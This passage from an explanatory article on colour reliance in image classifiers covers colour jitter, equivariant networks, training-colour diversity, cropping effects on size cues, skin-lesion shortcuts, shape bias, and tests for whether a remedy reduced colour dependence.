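| Equivariant with jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

The equivariant network shares its filters across only three hue angles. Its accuracy on flowers peaked when the pictures' hues were shifted by those angles and fell in between. Adding colour jitter during training raised accuracy between the angles and gave by far the best result on flowers. On ImageNet, the combination lowered accuracy on the original pictures by four percentage points. Lengyel and colleagues had kept the number of parameters equal, so the equivariant networks had fewer channels for other features. A hybrid that shared filters across hues only in the first two of its four stages avoided most of the loss in accuracy. With jitter, it scored 69.4 per cent on the original ImageNet pictures and 68.7 per cent on the hue-shifted ones.

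Using more angles can also produce impossible colours. For example, turning pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 60 degrees in this way gives (170, 170, −85). Replacing −85 with 0 and turning back gives (227, 57, 57), a duller red. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoid such errors by shifting the hue of the picture instead of the filter, and extend the method to saturation and lightness.

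### More colours in the training scenes

A developer can also train on objects in more colours. Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, tested this with computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects. Each object was a sphere, a cube or a cylinder, in one of two sizes and one of two materials. They trained a transformer to use the picture and a partial written description of it to fill in the description's missing words.

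The 75,000 training scenes left out certain combinations of colour and shape. For example, cubes might appear in red but not green, and cylinders in green but not red. Spheres appeared in every colour. The test scenes showed the missing combinations, such as green cubes. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on cubes and cylinders in the test scenes for each kind of missing word.

| Colours in training | Colour | Shape | Size | Material |
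|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.5 | 0.6 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| 27 | 67.5 | 1.5 | 97.6 | 96.7 |
| 64 | 73.0 | 48.5 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| 125 | 67.0 | 81.8 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| 216 | 77.9 | 90.0 | 97.7 | 97.2 |

With eight colours, the model almost never named the right shape on unseen combinations of shape and colour, although guessing among three shapes would have scored 33 per cent. It scored 99.6 per cent on familiar combinations, so it had evidently learned which shape went with which colour. With 216 colours, its accuracy on unseen combinations rose to 90 per cent. Accuracy on size and material was much less affected with eight colours, and 27 colours were enough to bring both close to their final level. Accuracy on colour also improved, although the model had to choose among 216 answers instead of eight.

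More scenes with the same eight colours did not help. Accuracy for shape was 2.1 per cent after training on an eighth of the scenes and 0.6 per cent after training on all of them. This fits the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, in which a network keeps its old rule if that rule also explains the extra examples. The theory also suggests why more colours help. A list matching colours to shapes needs eight entries for eight colours and 216 entries for 216 colours, while a rule based on shape stays the same length.

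Del Río and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the model lacked the capacity to memorise so many pairs. Shrinking the model trained on eight colours did not make it use shape, and enlarging the one trained on 216 raised its accuracy slightly. The mutual information between colour and shape in the training scenes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was a better predictor of performance. The model did better when colour revealed less about shape, with a correlation of −0.79 between mutual information and performance. Extra colours still helped when mutual information stayed about the same.

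Random hue changes had a smaller effect. They improved shape accuracy most with 64 colours, from 48.5 to 63.8 per cent. The gain was two percentage points with 216 colours, and there was none with eight. Accuracy on size and material rose by at most two points. On the colour task with 64 colours, accuracy for unseen combinations fell from 73.0 to 68.6 per cent.

Random hue changes had no effect with eight colours, which is odd because they should have broken the link between colour and shape. The written descriptions may explain this. The hue changes altered only the picture, so when the missing word was a shape, the text could still include the object's original colour. The model could have kept predicting "cube" from the word "red". An ordinary classifier receives no such text, so hue changes may well help it more than they did here.

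### What cropping does to size

Many ImageNet training recipes already vary the size of objects, roughly as jitter varies their colour. They cut out a random part with between 8 and 100 per cent of the picture's area and stretch it to 224 by 224 pixels. Lengyel and colleagues used a different common recipe for their larger photographs. It rescales each picture to 256 pixels, which removes differences in the original number of pixels, and then cuts out a random 224-pixel square without changing the scale again.

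If an object covers a share $s$ of a photograph and lies wholly inside a crop that keeps a share $q$, it covers $s/q$ of the crop. A lemon that covers 5 per cent of a photograph can therefore cover anything from 5 to 62.5 per cent of a training picture, and a melon that covers 20 per cent can cover anything from 20 to 100 per cent. Size would no longer separate them reliably, even if melons always looked four times as large as lemons in the photographs.

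Cropping leaves the lemon yellow, however. Training that crops and stretches photographs without changing their colours weakens size as a cue but not colour, which may give colour an advantage over size in the resulting networks. To test this directly, researchers could train the same network with and without stretching and measure how much it relies on each cue.

To keep size as a cue, a developer would have to show the network every picture at the same scale and add a border to small pictures instead of stretching them. The scale must also relate pixels to real lengths. If a skin camera records 20 pixels per millimetre, a mole 6 millimetres wide covers 120 pixels. If the picture is then shrunk to half its width and height, the mole covers 60 pixels, the same as a 3-millimetre mole at full scale. The network could tell their sizes apart only if it also received the scale as an input. Everyday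 photographs rarely come with a scale, so the network would need the distance to the object or something of known size beside it.

### When colour is evidence

If a classifier sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, colour jitter may teach it something false by turning a ripe tomato green and keeping the label "ripe". Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about birds, flowers and vegetables in *Planckian Jitter*. Strong colour changes suit cars and chairs, which come in many colours, but they remove information that helps identify many natural things.

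Their alternative imitates only changes in lighting, from orange light at 3,000 kelvin to bluish light at 15,000. A purple flower may look warmer or cooler, as it would with a change of white balance, but it does not turn green. In tests on birds and on fruit and vegetables, accuracy stayed stable between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin. Joining the activations of two networks, one trained with each kind of jitter, improved accuracy by more than 5 per cent on several tasks.

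It also makes sense to limit colour changes when training on images of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in how strongly they stain, but the contrast between the two dyes is evidence the network can use. Varying stain strength during training would preserve that contrast, whereas random hue shifts across the whole colour wheel would teach the network to ignore which dye is which.

Skin lesions are a harder case because other cues can partly replace colour. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, trained separate networks on versions of lesion photographs that kept only some of the cues. They shuffled all the pixels to keep only colour, and turned the photographs into something like pencil sketches to remove it. Colour was more informative on its own than shape or texture. Yet removing it hurt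 performance less than this result would suggest, apparently because shape and texture are informative in combination. The shuffled images also kept the number of dark pixels, so they probably revealed the lesion's size, which Lucieri and colleagues count as part of its shape.

They also tested a training method that favours shape. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the information about edges, while the amplitudes carry much of the colour. The method replaces each picture's amplitudes with those of another picture but keeps the original phases and label.

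On two tasks with several kinds of lesion, this lowered accuracy from 69.1 to 66.1 per cent and from 85.9 to 82.8. On two sets for telling melanoma from harmless moles, accuracy fell from 82.0 to 80.4 per cent in one and rose from 88.45 to 88.62 in the other, although Lucieri and colleagues write that it fell in all four cases. The opposite method, which keeps a picture's own amplitudes, raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent on the last set but lowered it on both tasks with several kinds of lesion. All these tests used photographs from the same collections as the training pictures, so they show how the training affects accuracy on familiar images but not whether it would help in another clinic.

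### Does more reliance on shape make a network robust?

Many researchers have hoped that a network would cope better with unfamiliar images if it relied on shape, as people mostly do. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared two networks of the same design on 128 ImageNet classes. One was trained partly on edge drawings and similar pictures, which emphasise shape, and the other partly on shuffled patches, which emphasise texture. Across 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and blur, the shape network averaged 45.6 per cent accuracy and the texture network 41.3. But the texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on rubber-like stretching (60.5 against 56.6 per cent), changes that disturb outlines more than texture.

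Which cue worked better also depended on the objects. Networks given only texture distinguished 64 kinds of animal with 74 per cent accuracy, against 69 per cent for networks given only shape. For 64 kinds of man-made object, the shape networks did better, with 71 per cent against 62. Colour may explain part of the result for animals, because the shuffled patches used for texture keep the colour of fur and feathers, while the edge drawings used for shape have no colour.

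Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and shape bias did not predict robustness in general. However, at least among networks without adversarial training, those with a stronger shape bias tended to recognise sketches and other renditions somewhat better.

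Some training methods increase both shape bias and robustness. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) repainted random areas of training pictures in the styles of different paintings. Their networks, which label every pixel of a scene, then relied less on texture and did much better on damaged pictures, though modestly worse on the originals. But the shape bias may not be what made them robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that repainting helps classifiers because it varies the training pictures strongly, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. A developer who wants a classifier to withstand changes of colour should therefore vary the colours directly rather than rely on shape bias.

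### Evidence or shortcut?

A developer can first ask whether changing only the colour would change the correct label. A tomato that turned green would no longer be labelled ripe, but a school bus painted red would still be a bus. In many other cases, colour doesn't determine the label but is still good evidence for it. Dyeing a Kentucky warbler wouldn't change its species, for example, but its natural yellow helps identify it because wild birds of that species are yellow wherever they are photographed. The developer therefore also has to ask whether the link between colour and label will hold where the classifier will be used. A practical way to check is to compare the link in pictures from several hospitals, cameras or regions.

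Reducing reliance on colour may help for one colour in a photograph but not for another. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) examined classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers did not use the colour feature that dermatologists consider relevant, but they did use the colour of the patient's skin and the colourful patches that appear beside harmless moles in one image collection. Colour jitter would alter the lesion's colour as well as that of the patches. Covering the patches or cropping them out would remove that shortcut without changing the lesion's colour.

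Hiding the object is a useful check for such shortcuts. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) reports that networks classified lesions better from the surrounding skin alone than from maps of features that doctors consider meaningful. If a network can classify a lesion when the lesion is hidden, the surroundings or the way the picture was taken must contain information about the label. Repeating the test in greyscale would show how much of that information comes from colour.

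For the object's own colour, the developer can train one network in colour and one in greyscale, then compare them on labelled pictures from a new source. If the colour network is more accurate on familiar pictures but less accurate on the new ones, colour was acting as a shortcut. If it is more accurate on both, its colour information is probably worth keeping. Lengyel and colleagues found a similar crossover with digits whose ten typical hues lay 36 degrees apart. A network that largely ignored hue did better than one that kept it once the hues within each class had a standard deviation of 48 degrees or more.

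### Did the remedy change reliance?

A training method can make a classifier more accurate without much reducing its reliance on colour. In experiments by Lengyel and colleagues, AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of a picture, raised accuracy on flowers from 66.8 to 75.5 per cent, but accuracy on hue-shifted flowers rose only from 13.4 to 16.0 per cent. Relative accuracy (accuracy on the hue-shifted flowers divided by accuracy on the originals) went from 0.20 to 0.21, so the network was almost as sensitive to hue as before. Colour jitter improved accuracy on the original flowers by just two points, but it raised relative accuracy from 0.20 to nearly 1.

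Even that result needs a stricter test, because jitter had trained the network on the same kind of change. Rotating every hue in a picture by the same angle also preserves the differences between hues. Purple petals and green leaves both change colour but still contrast with each other, and a network could still use that contrast. A conflict test would be better, recolouring only the object to match the typical colour of another class while keeping its brightness the same.

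The developer should test the old and new classifiers on the same pairs of original and recoloured pictures, using only pairs whose originals both classifiers label correctly. If recolouring changes the old classifier's label in 80 of 200 such pairs and the new one's in 20, the remedy has cut the rate of changed labels from 40 to 10 per cent. Better recognition of the originals cannot explain this difference, because both classifiers labelled them all correctly. The developer should also count how many of the changed labels match the class whose colour the object now has, since other wrong labels may only mean that the picture looked strange. If the new classifier is less accurate than the old one on the full set of original pictures, the remedy has probably removed colour information that the classifier needed.
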